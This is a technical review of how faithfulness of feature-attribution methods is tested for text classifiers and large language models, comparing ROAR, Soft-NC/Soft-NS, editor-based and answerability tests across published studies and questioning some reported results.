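In one thought experiment, a BERT classifier is trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To score a word, a user replaces it with the mask token and compares the predictions. The mask never appeared in the classifier's training data, so its prediction depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights. One training run might give the mask a 0.5 probability of being positive and another 0.9. A word with a probability of 0.95 in both models would then score 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second,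 although both had learned the same thing about it. People who read a heatmap don't expect it to depend on such accidents. The same objection applies to comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

### Retraining on altered inputs

Hooker and colleagues' answer is ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Compute attribution scores for every training and test example.
2. Replace the highest-scoring fraction of each input, such as 10% or 50%, with an uninformative value.
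3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set. A larger fall means better attribution scores.

Hooker and colleagues used synthetic data to show the benefit of retraining. Only four of the 16 features were informative, and they tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all 12 and started on the informative ones.

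In one set of image experiments, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random scores. SmoothGrad did worse than a single estimate, though a variant that squares the gradients before averaging them did much better than random.

The main objection to ROAR is that it replaces the model under examination. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed features were very probably informative to the original model too. A small fall is harder to interpret. For example, some sentiment classifiers rely mainly on a rating such as "7 / 10". If someone removes the ratings and retrains, the new classifier can learn from words like "dreadful", and its accuracy may hardly change. ROAR would then give a poor score to an attribution that correctly highlighted the rating.

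Hooker and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden fall in accuracy at higher levels of removal, when the last redundant feature is removed. That won't help here, because a faithful ranking need not place words that the original model ignored near the top. *GANMEX* (2020) accordingly says that ROAR indicates which features matter in the dataset more than it indicates how one model works.

Retraining can also introduce new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. In text, a method that blanked out adjectives in negative reviews and nouns in positive ones would leave gaps that revealed the label.

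*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that blurring the attribution maps before running ROAR is a more direct way to get misleading results from ROAR. Blurring uses only the map itself, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another simple filter improved it in 74. Both also improved most results on ROAD, a variant of ROAR intended to reduce such problems.

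The likely reason is that blurring makes the removed pixels form solid patches. On a dataset of bird photographs, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither choice used any knowledge of the network. Song and colleagues tested only images, but text could plausibly have a similar bias, since deleting a whole phrase often destroys more meaning than deleting the same number of scattered words.

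Hase and colleagues instead change the original training. They train the model on each normal example and on a copy with the same label but with 50% to 95% of the tokens removed at random. Because the model has already been trained on incomplete text, researchers can test the same model they want to explain. This training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on six text datasets, and reduced the problem much more than choosing a better replacement for the missing words did.

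Hase and colleagues also compared methods with equal computing budgets. One baseline was random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the set with the best comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Only their own search method consistently beat it, while LIME and integrated gradients did not. However, random search optimises the same measure used to evaluate it.

Training on fragments is less useful for explaining an existing language model, such as an off-the-shelf chatbot, because the required fine-tuning might change the behaviour one wants to explain. Soft perturbation metrics, which blank out only part of each embedding, are another attempt to make the altered inputs less extreme.

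### Rewriting the important words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh leave the model unchanged and make the altered text more natural. A second language model, the editor, rewrites the highly scored tokens to change the first model's label. They consider an attribution more faithful if the editor can change the label by rewriting fewer tokens.

The editors, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J-6B, were trained to restore texts with 5% to 50% of their tokens masked, given each text's label. The test masks the top 10% of tokens and gives the editor the label that the classifier ranked second, so for a positive film review, the editor is meant to fill the gaps with negative words. If the label doesn't flip, the test masks another 10%, up to a limit of 50%.

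The classifier was Gemma-2b, either fine-tuned for each dataset or in its instruction-tuned version without further training. All the attributions were contrastive, comparing the predicted label with the runner-up. These are the results for 200 short film reviews from SST-2 with the Pythia-1.4B editor:

| Method | Fine-tuned: tokens masked | Fine-tuned: labels flipped | Instruction-tuned: tokens masked | Instruction-tuned: labels flipped |
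|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, L1 | 33.5% | 67.5% | 41.4% | 34.5% |
| Gradient norm, L2 | 33.4% | 66.5% | 41.5% | 34.0% |
| Erasure | 35.5% | 56.5% | 40.8% | 29.5% |
| Gradient × input | 40.5% | 32.0% | 42.9% | 27.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 22.0% | 43.6% | 28.0% |
| Random | 44.6% | 22.5% | 44.8% | 21.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7% | 18.5% | 44.7% | 23.5% |

Erasure is a leave-one-out method that replaces one token's embedding at a time with zeros. With the fine-tuned model, erasure and the gradient norms do much better than random scores, but KernelSHAP and integrated gradients do not. The differences are much smaller with the instruction-tuned model.

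The percentages of masked tokens understate the differences, because a review whose label never flips counts as 50%. Excluding those reviews, successful edits needed about 26% of the tokens masked with both the L1 norm and random scores, but the editor flipped three times as many labels with the norm.

The dataset also matters. On AG-News, which has four news topics, the fine-tuned model's results with the same editor ranged only from 42.0% for erasure to 44.0% for random scores. With the instruction-tuned model, no method consistently beat random. A few methods appear to beat it with the GPT-J editor, but those averages are doubtful. KernelSHAP's is 37.2%, but only 19% of the labels flipped, so the average should have been at least 42.4% even if every successful edit had needed just 10% of the tokens.

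### How unusual the altered texts were

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also measured how often each kind of replacement produced an out-of-distribution text. They calculated the negative log-likelihood of 200 original reviews, which is high when a model gives a text low probability. An altered review counted as out of distribution if its value was above the 99th percentile of the originals. For tokens chosen by the L1 gradient norm on SST-2, the rates were:

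| Replacement | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B editor | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Deletion | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Blocked attention | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| Mask token | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Unknown token | 0.6% | 97.5% |

For the instruction-tuned model, almost every review with unknown tokens was abnormal, while the editor's reviews were nearly as normal as the originals. The rate of abnormal reviews after deletion rose to 81.4% when KernelSHAP chose the tokens, although deletion looks fairly safe in this table.

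Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute the fine-tuned model's low rates to greater resilience, but they also cite evidence that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect unusual text. A rate of 0.6% could therefore mean that the detector no longer works well. The rankings of the attribution methods are better evidence of resilience. They were similar for all seven ways of replacing tokens with the fine-tuned model, but only for the three editors with the instruction-tuned model.

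This is a strong reason not to trust simple deletion or masking tests on off-the-shelf models. But the editor test also has weaknesses. An editor can reverse a review without changing its most important word. If "truly" is masked in "a truly brilliant film", the editor could write "a hardly brilliant film", and "truly" would look important. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the classifier. The test may favour gradient norms too, because both measure how easily changing a token affects the prediction, in any direction.

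### Why integrated gradients may have done badly

The poor result for integrated gradients is less certain than the others because it may come from the approximation. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used a zero baseline and only five steps, far fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed.

They also calculated the contrastive scores differently for integrated gradients and KernelSHAP. For the other methods, they subtracted the scores for the runner-up label from those for the predicted label. For these two, they first divided each set of scores by its L2 norm:

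$$S^C = \frac{S^t}{\|S^t\|} - \frac{S^f}{\|S^f\|}$$

where $S^t$ contains the scores for the predicted label and $S^f$ those for the runner-up. Suppose two words score 4 and 3 for "positive", and 0.4 and 0.3 for "negative". Their contribution to the difference is 3.6 and 2.7, so both clearly favour "positive". But each pair becomes 0.8 and 0.6 after the division, and the contrastive scores are 0 and 0. The division discards the size of the effects, which is often what separates the two labels.

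KernelSHAP's scores also depend on the number of masked inputs, which the paper does not report. The study does not show that either method is generally no better than random.

### Rationales that the model writes itself

You can also ask a chatbot which words mattered, which is much simpler than computing attributions. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared such self-written rationales with attention weights, plain gradients and gradient × input, but did not include an inference-based method.

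Their faithfulness test masks the chosen words and counts how often the label flips. To make the comparison fairer, each method could choose only as many words as people had marked in that text. The test initially failed on two of the three datasets because the off-the-shelf models performed poorly on the tasks. On e-SNLI, Llama-2 answered "entailment" more than 80% of the time. Masking the entire input changed none of its labels, so no choice of words could have scored as faithful.

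Fayyaz and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models. These are the percentages of labels that flipped on e-SNLI afterwards:

| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Self-written rationale | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Attention | 43.7 | 31.3 | 29.7 |
| Plain gradient | 50.0 | 46.7 | 45.0 |
| Gradient × input | 41.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Marked by people | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
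| All words | 68.7 | 57.3 | 81.3 |

The better gradient method beat the self-written rationales for every combination of fine-tuned model and dataset, but attention did not always beat them. For Mistral and Llama-3, masking the words that the model named had less effect than masking random words.

Part of that result may come from models failing to follow instructions. A model asked for four words might return two, or words that don't occur in the text, and the test would then mask fewer words than it allows. This is still a practical problem with self-written rationales, but it doesn't prove that the model was wrong about the words it did name.

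The result is also limited evidence about ordinary chatbots because the models were fine-tuned. They were already good at the third dataset, where the task is to identify the medical occupation of the person in a short biography. Before fine-tuning, gradients beat self-written rationales on this dataset for Mistral and Llama-2, but Llama-3's own rationales flipped 36.9% of labels, compared with 28.8% for gradient × input. With only about 100 biographies, this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that gradients will always do better. All the open models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at identifying the words they used.

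### Agreement with people

Fayyaz and colleagues measured agreement with human rationales using an F1 score, which combines the share of the method's words that people also marked with the share of people's words that the method also chose. For example, people marked "five" and "ten" to explain why "five children" contradicts "ten children", while GPT-4 Turbo chose "children" and "ten". Only "ten" matches, so both shares are one half and the F1 score is 50%.

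After fine-tuning, a gradient method agreed best with people in seven of the nine combinations of open model and dataset. In the other two, Llama-2 and Llama-3 on the biographies, the models' self-written rationales agreed best. The gradient methods' lead on FEVER is less impressive because their best scores there were 36% to 40%, while random words scored 34%.

On the biographies, the fine-tuned Llama-3's self-written rationales had an F1 score of 59.8%, compared with 46.7% for gradient × input. But masking the words in the self-written rationales flipped only 16.1% of labels, while masking the words selected by gradient × input flipped 18.8%. The difference in flips is small, but the self-written rationales were not more faithful on this test, despite being much more convincing.

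The BERT-era results have a similar pattern. In DeYoung and colleagues' comparison, attention agreed with human rationales better than gradients or LIME did on five of seven datasets, but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three on all seven. Annotators don't fully agree with one another either. The average annotator's F1 score against the majority was about 80% on film reviews and 62% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages.

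Researchers can still use human rationales to test faithfulness by masking them and observing how the model's predictions change. In seven of Fayyaz and colleagues' nine fine-tuned cases, masking the words that people had marked flipped more labels than masking the words chosen by any attribution method. The people knew nothing about the model's internals, so the attribution methods evidently missed some of the words that influenced the model most. Researchers can check faithfulness more directly by planting shortcuts, which are clues built into the training data.

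### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Two more recent comparisons use fine-tuned BERT-type classifiers, and neither adds much independent evidence of faithfulness.

Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025), in *PLEX*, trained a small network to predict a word's LIME or SHAP score from BERT's internal vectors. After training, the network can score a new sentence without running BERT on altered versions of it. They report about 92% agreement with LIME and SHAP on four tasks, including sentiment and fake news detection. Because the network was trained on LIME and SHAP scores, this agreement shows that it imitates them well, including any mistakes they make. Removing the words it scored highest lowered accuracy about as much as removing the words LIME and SHAP scored highest. This is better evidence of faithfulness, although, as usual with such tests, the shortened sentences may be out of distribution.

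*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and attention rollout on SST-2 with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Integrated gradients gave the most stable and intuitive heatmaps, with high scores for words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". KernelSHAP's scores varied between runs, and attention often highlighted punctuation and other structural tokens.

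Kancharla measured something different from Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict their near-random result for integrated gradients on the same dataset. Kancharla judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words could plausibly have influenced the prediction, without removing or rewriting them, so the result is mainly evidence of plausibility.

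## Faithfulness tests for generated text

Faithfulness tests for classifiers compare the probability of one label before and after an edit to the input. The same comparison works badly for generated text because a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Zhao and Shan found that the probability of the original token often fell almost to zero whether they removed the highly scored parts of the input or kept only those parts.

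Suppose a model gives "barking" a probability of 0.40. Removing the words that Method 1 ranks highest lowers it to 0.0004, and removing Method 2's top words lowers it to 0.00004. The drops are 0.3996 and 0.39996, so a test based on the drop barely separates the methods, although removing Method 2's words left the token ten times less likely. This is less of a problem when classifying reviews with two labels, because the model still has to divide its probability between the two labels even when the remaining words make no sense.

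Logarithms would separate the two methods, by 2.3. Zhao and Shan instead compare the model's whole next-token distribution before the edit, $P$, with the distribution after it, $P'$, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_v \left(\sqrt{P(v)} - \sqrt{P'(v)}\right)^2}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no possible token in common. Here are some invented probabilities for a vocabulary of three tokens:

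| Input | "barking" | "running" | "biting" | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Edit 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Edit 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Edit 3 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

Edits 1 and 2 both halve the probability of "barking", but Edit 2 has a larger distance because it changes the probabilities of the other tokens more. Edit 3 makes "barking" more likely, yet its distance is also larger than Edit 1's because the measure does not reflect the direction of change. A test built on this measure therefore counts a word as important even if it made the output less likely. The test can also give a lower score to a heatmap that correctly explains a single token, because words that affect only the other tokens also contribute to the distance.

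### Soft-NC and Soft-NS

Zhao and Shan combined this distance with two measures that Zhao and Aletras proposed in 2023 for BERT-type classifiers. Instead of removing a fixed set of top words, these measures randomly damage the input in proportion to the attribution scores. Both measures require every score $s_i$ to lie between 0 and 1.

For sufficiency, each number in the embedding of token $i$ survives with probability $s_i$ and otherwise becomes zero. A token with a score of 0.8 and an embedding of 4,096 numbers keeps about 3,277 of them. For comprehensiveness, each number survives with probability $1 - s_i$, so the same token keeps about 819. A third run sets every embedding to zero. If $D_{\text{keep}}$, $D_{\text{remove}}$ and $D_0$ are the Hellinger distances between the original prediction and the predictions in these three runs, then

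$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

Higher is better for both normalised sufficiency (NS) and normalised comprehensiveness (NC), unlike for the original sufficiency measure. If blanking everything moves the prediction by 0.8, keeping only the important parts moves it by 0.2, and removing them moves it by 0.6, then NS and NC both equal 0.75.

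Dividing by $D_0$ is meant to make different inputs comparable, but the result can be very large when a blank input gives nearly the same prediction as the real one. Suppose a model answers "true" to a yes/no question with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.8 when every embedding is zero. $D_0$ is then only 0.10. If removing the important words lowers the probability to 0.5, the distance is 0.32 and Soft-NC is 3.2, and a few values this large can dominate an average.

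For longer responses, Zhao and Shan compute the measures at every fifth generated token and average the results. The scores at each step cover all earlier tokens, including those the model generated. A method can therefore do well late in a response by highlighting the model's own words, which may reveal little about the prompt's influence.

The soft measures were meant to reduce the out-of-distribution problem, but an embedding with a fifth of its numbers set to zero still matches no word. Using zeros also favours attribution methods that represent missing information the same way. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, for example, instead treats a missing token as unknown and weights the alternatives by their probability, so its scores measure something different from what these measures test.

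### ReAGent's results in 2024

Zhao and Shan used Soft-NC and Soft-NS to compare seven other methods with ReAGent, which replaces random groups of tokens with another model's predictions. They tested three models from the GPT family and three from the OPT family, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. In LongRA, one of three tasks, the model has to predict a word from a related word earlier in the text, with an irrelevant sentence in between. If the text mentions Tennessee and ends with "I was staying in my favorite city,", the model should continue with "Nashville". In TellMeWhy, the model has to explain why a character in a short story did something, and in WikiBio it has to continue a biography. The inputs were short, averaging 35 to 50 tokens.

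The results are logarithms of each method's score divided by the score for random attributions, so zero means no better than random. These are the averages over the six models for the best of the methods:

| Method | LongRA, NC / NS | TellMeWhy, NC / NS | WikiBio, NC / NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 1.101 / −0.116 | 1.892 / −0.029 | 0.108 / 0.510 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.865 / 0.451 | 1.536 / 0.045 | 1.384 / 0.765 |
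| LIME | 0.412 / −0.012 | 0.249 / −0.091 | 1.906 / 0.461 |
| ReAGent | 5.402 / 1.136 | 4.504 / 1.024 | 1.982 / 1.087 |

ReAGent was also the only method that beat random attributions in all 36 combinations of model, task and measure. Its advantage shrank as the task became more open-ended. On WikiBio, integrated gradients scored higher than ReAGent on both measures with all three GPT models.

The size of ReAGent's lead on LongRA is hard to interpret. If the logarithms are natural, 5.402 means ReAGent's Soft-NC was about 220 times the random score, compared with 6 times for integrated gradients. Soft-NC is usually no more than about 1, so the random attributions must have changed the predictions very little, and small differences in that change would alter every ratio in the table.

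ReAGent's settings also matter, although Zhao and Shan describe its results as insensitive to them within the ranges they tried. In the seven runs they list on LongRA with the smallest GPT model, Soft-NC ranged from 1.48 to 4.01, and the main comparison includes the highest value. Three of the seven runs scored below the 1.83 that integrated gradients scored on the same model and task.

In another of their tests, ReAGent replaced tokens with random words instead of plausible ones, and its Soft-NC rose for all six models and its Soft-NS for four. Those runs took thousands of steps instead of hundreds, and ReAGent's scores become more concentrated on a few tokens the longer it runs. Part of the improvement may therefore come from this concentration rather than from a better choice of important words.

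### How much text each method keeps

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) raises a more general objection. Soft-NS uses attribution scores as the probabilities of keeping each token, so a method that assigns higher scores keeps more of the input. That method can then get a better Soft-NS simply because the model sees more text.

Suppose two methods score a four-word input, and each score is used as the probability of keeping that word. Method 1 gives 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and Method 2 gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. Both rank the first word highest and the other three equally, but Method 1 keeps $0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2$ words on average, while Method 2 keeps 3.0. When the sufficiency test compares the two methods, the model therefore receives an average of 30% of the words for Method 1 and 75% for Method 2.

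Huang and Chan measured the effect on IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Average number of tokens kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

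Random scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own, Grad-ELLM, which kept far more tokens than the other six. The test is therefore clearly measuring something other than faithfulness, probably the number of tokens in the second column.

Their remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a target $\pi$:

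$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. In the example, a power of about 4.6 turns Method 2's scores into 0.62, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.19, which add up to 1.2. Both methods now keep the same amount of text, and the words' ranking by score hasn't changed. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, average 15 random masks at each value, and report the area under the resulting curve as π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. For π-Soft-NC, $\pi$ is the share of the input that the test removes, because this test damages each token in proportion to its score. In their version, a token's embedding is either kept whole or set entirely to zero.

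The adjustment removes an unfair advantage, but the result still depends on the sizes of the scores as well as on how they rank the words. After the adjustment, Method 1 keeps the first word with a probability of 0.9 and Method 2 with a probability of only 0.62, so Method 1 will do better on sufficiency if the first word is the one that matters. This is reasonable if users treat the scores as probabilities of importance, as Huang and Chan intend, but most attribution scores mean something else. Integrated gradients scores, for example, are shares of a change in the output and can be negative. Testers must first convert them to numbers between 0 and 1, and different conversions can give different results.

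Scores of exactly zero cause a further difficulty because they stay zero when raised to any positive power. If 60% of a method's scores are zero, no positive power can make the method keep half of the input on average.

Huang and Chan also checked whether their measures simply reward heatmaps that spread the scores widely. They point out that random scores are the most evenly spread of all and do poorly, so spread alone is not enough for a good result. A widely spread heatmap could still have an advantage over a concentrated one with equally good information, which matters because Grad-ELLM's heatmaps are unusually spread out.

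### Classification and generation side by side

Huang and Chan tested nine sets of scores, including random ones, on three classification datasets and two generation datasets. The classification tasks are label-word tasks for off-the-shelf chat models, and the test looks only at the label word. The datasets are IMDb, the shorter SST-2 reviews and BoolQ's yes/no questions. TellMeWhy and WikiBio are the generation datasets. Averaging the published areas within each group gives these results for π-Soft-NS, followed by π-Soft-NC:

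| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, classification | Llama-3.1-8B, generation | Mistral-7B, classification | Mistral-7B, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.46 / 0.87 | 0.37 / 0.64 | 0.34 / 0.43 | 0.40 / 0.60 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.51 / 0.77 | 0.47 / 0.77 | 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.63 |
| Plain gradient | 0.51 / 0.97 | 0.49 / 0.74 | 0.43 / 0.45 | 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Gradient × input | 0.51 / 0.97 | 0.49 / 0.74 | 0.43 / 0.46 | 0.53 / 0.55 |
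| Integrated gradients | 0.51 / 0.96 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.51 / 0.57 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 / 0.98 | 0.49 / 0.75 | 0.43 / 0.46 | 0.51 / 0.61 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.51 / 0.76 | 0.47 / 0.77 | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.70 |
| ReAGent | 0.48 / 0.87 | 0.43 / 0.60 | 0.39 / 0.45 | 0.47 / 0.59 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.51 / 1.05 | 0.46 / 0.72 | 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.50 / 0.62 |

On sufficiency, every method beats random scores in all four columns, but none is clearly best. Seven of the eight methods tie at 0.51 for classification with Llama. Value Zeroing does best for classification with Mistral but falls behind all the gradient methods for generation.

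Comprehensiveness separates the methods more, and their order depends on the task. With both models, attention and Value Zeroing do worse than random scores for classification but rank in the top two for generation. With Mistral, the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients do better than random scores for classification but worse for generation. A method chosen for its classification results could therefore easily be one of the worst for explaining generated text. The generation results come from only two datasets, so the top methods may not be the same on other tasks. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, attention came first for generation, at 0.53, but Value Zeroing reached only 0.47.

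Huang and Chan emphasise the average over all five datasets, on which Grad-ELLM has the best π-Soft-NC for both models. It scored 0.919 on Llama, compared with 0.887 for DeepLIFT in second place, and 0.520 on Mistral, compared with 0.517 for the second-place method. The lead on Mistral is too small to mean much. The lead on Llama comes from BoolQ, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 and even random scores reached 1.888. Values this far above 1 arise when a blank input gives nearly the same answer as the real one. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing ranks first on both models, though narrowly on Mistral, and attention ranks first on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Grad-ELLM also had an advantage because its number of layers was tuned on these same measures, while the other methods mostly ran with default settings.

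ReAGent did much worse than in Zhao and Shan's comparison. Its average π-Soft-NC on Llama was the lowest of the nine sets of scores, slightly below random, and only random scores had a lower average π-Soft-NS on either model. But Huang and Chan limited it to 32 steps to save computation. Zhao and Shan had allowed up to 3,000, and their runs needed far more than 32 on average, so the lower limit probably cut many runs short. The result shows that ReAGent is a poor choice with so few steps, but not how faithful the full method is on these models.

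The areas also don't show where on the curve the methods differ. For SST-2 on Llama, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when the test kept about 50% to 65% of the input. On comprehensiveness, some methods did better than random scores once the test removed 60% or more. Huang and Chan say it is unclear whether the models need more context to do the task or the methods rank the wrong words highest. If the models need more context, the test would be uninformative for much of its range. When a model can't classify a ten-word sentence from any three of its words, every method fails at that point, and averaging over the whole curve shrinks the differences between methods.

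In a further experiment, Huang and Chan reused the attention weights from the original input when they ran the model on the damaged one, so the model couldn't redirect its attention to the remaining words. On Llama, Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh in average comprehensiveness and Value Zeroing came first. On Mistral, Grad-ELLM stayed first. Value Zeroing's result on Llama is not surprising, because it computes its scores by removing a token's content with the attention weights held fixed, which closely resembles the test. Neither version of the test is more correct. Both measure what the model took from each word in the original run, but recomputing attention also measures how well the model can manage without the word.

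For the classification datasets, Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests, counting how often the label flipped. Value Zeroing did best on the deletion test with Llama, and attention did best with Mistral, although both had done badly on π-Soft-NC for classification. The two kinds of test are supposed to measure the same property, but they disagree even on the same models and datasets.

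### HETA's comparison

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports by far the largest improvements on Soft-NC and Soft-NS. On LongRA with GPT-J, HETA has a Soft-NC of 10.3, and the next-best method has 2.05. The tables include negative values, which neither measure can produce, so the numbers are presumably logarithms of the ratio to the random score, like Zhao and Shan's. If they are natural logarithms, 10.3 corresponds to about 30,000 times the random score.

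There are strong reasons not to rely on these comparisons. Five of the nine baseline rows for GPT-J match the six-model averages that Zhao and Shan published in 2024, to within rounding. Four of the five have a different method's name. These are the Soft-NC values, with HETA's figure first and Zhao and Shan's second:

| Name in HETA's GPT-J results | Name in Zhao and Shan's averages | LongRA | TellMeWhy | WikiBio |
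|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Gradient × input | 1.42 / 1.423 | 1.46 / 1.463 | 0.49 / 0.490 |
| Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | 1.87 / 1.865 | 1.54 / 1.536 | 1.38 / 1.384 |
| TDD-backward | GradientSHAP | 1.10 / 1.101 | 1.89 / 1.892 | 0.11 / 0.108 |
| Attention rollout | LIME | 0.41 / 0.412 | 0.25 / 0.249 | 1.91 / 1.906 |
| fAML | Attention rollout | 0.21 / 0.209 | 0.05 / 0.047 | 0.21 / 0.211 |

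The Soft-NS values in these rows match too. The averages also differ from Zhao and Shan's results for GPT-J. For example, integrated gradients had a Soft-NC of 4.885 on LongRA with GPT-J, not 1.87.

The results for Llama-3.1-70B have a similar overlap. The LongRA figures for the same five methods match Zhao and Shan's three-task averages for OPT-6.7B, an older model from a different family. For instance, ContextCite's 1.17 and 0.58 are Zhao and Shan's values for attention.

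A second problem is that HETA's reported alignment scores are higher than their definition allows. Pramanik and colleagues built texts from an irrelevant story passage and a science passage that contains the answer to a question. They scale the attribution scores for the whole text to add up to 1, then subtract the attribution on important tokens in the story from the attribution on those in the science passage. HETA's attribution scores are never negative, so this difference can't be greater than 1, but the reported values are between 4.25 and 5.10.

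The written summary is also inconsistent with the table in places. It describes ReAGent as consistently second to HETA, but on LongRA with GPT-J, two other baselines have a higher Soft-NC than ReAGent's 1.68. HETA may still be a good method, but showing that would require new runs of HETA and the baselines on the same models.

### Noiser and the answerability test

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues compared Noiser, which adds a small amount of noise to one token's embedding at a time, with nine other methods on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The models had 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The faithfulness score is again a log ratio to random, but it uses the sum of Soft-NC and Soft-NS. These are the averages over the models for four of the ten methods:

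| Method | Known facts | LongRA | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |

The known facts are prompts such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "basketball". Noiser beat all nine alternatives on all three tasks with every model. Occlusion, the simplest inference-based method, came second on LongRA and WikiBio, ahead of every gradient-based method.

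In the LongRA results, eight of the nine baselines have identical scores, to four decimal places, for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models. Two different models would almost never agree so exactly, so at least one of these columns is doubtful. Without the larger Gemma model, Noiser still comes first, at 4.85, and occlusion second, at 2.92.

A more serious limitation is that the test doesn't control how much of the input each method keeps. If Noiser's scores are higher on average, part of its lead could come from keeping more of the input, as in the IMDb results above. Huang and Chan did not include Noiser in their comparison, so nobody has shown how it performs when every method keeps the same amount.

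Ghasemi Madani and colleagues present the limit on the noise as the key to Noiser's results. On the known facts, this limit had the best average, 1.81. Scaling the noise by its expected length, which needs no search for the limit, came close at 1.72 and did better on both Gemma models.

They also propose a test that doesn't damage any embeddings. It gives the half of the prompt's words with the highest scores to a judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, and asks it to guess the missing word. The answerability rate is the share of prompts for which the judge guesses correctly. The answerability score is the total attribution on the selected words, counted only where the judge is right. The averages on the known facts were:

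| Method | Answerability rate | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 16% | 0.081 |
| Integrated gradients | 20% | 0.139 |
| Gradient × input | 31% | 0.226 |
| LIME | 39% | 0.278 |
| Noiser | 45% | 0.438 |
| Occlusion | 51% | 0.356 |

Occlusion picked more useful words than Noiser, which gave its chosen words more weight. The rate is the better guide, because a method can raise its score by concentrating its weight on fewer words without changing their ranking. A related test removed the lowest-scoring words one at a time until the judge failed. Occlusion also did best there, needing the smallest share of the prompt.

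The three methods with the highest answerability rates are all inference-based. But answerability measures whether a different, much larger model can predict the answer from the words. That model will probably predict "basketball" from "LeBron James" even if the model under examination relied mostly on "sport". Ghasemi Madani and colleagues therefore classify answerability as a measure of plausibility, so it can't show which method is most faithful.

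### Tests on a whole response

The soft measures cover one token at a time. For ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures that cover a complete response, with prompt sentences as the units.

The top-$k$ log-probability drop removes the $k$ highest-scoring sentences and measures how much less likely the original response becomes:

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x \text{ without its top } k \text{ sentences})$$

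This is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale, so it avoids the problem of probabilities that all fall close to zero. For $k = 1$, leave-one-out always gets the best possible score because it ranks the sentences by exactly this drop, but other methods can beat it for larger $k$.

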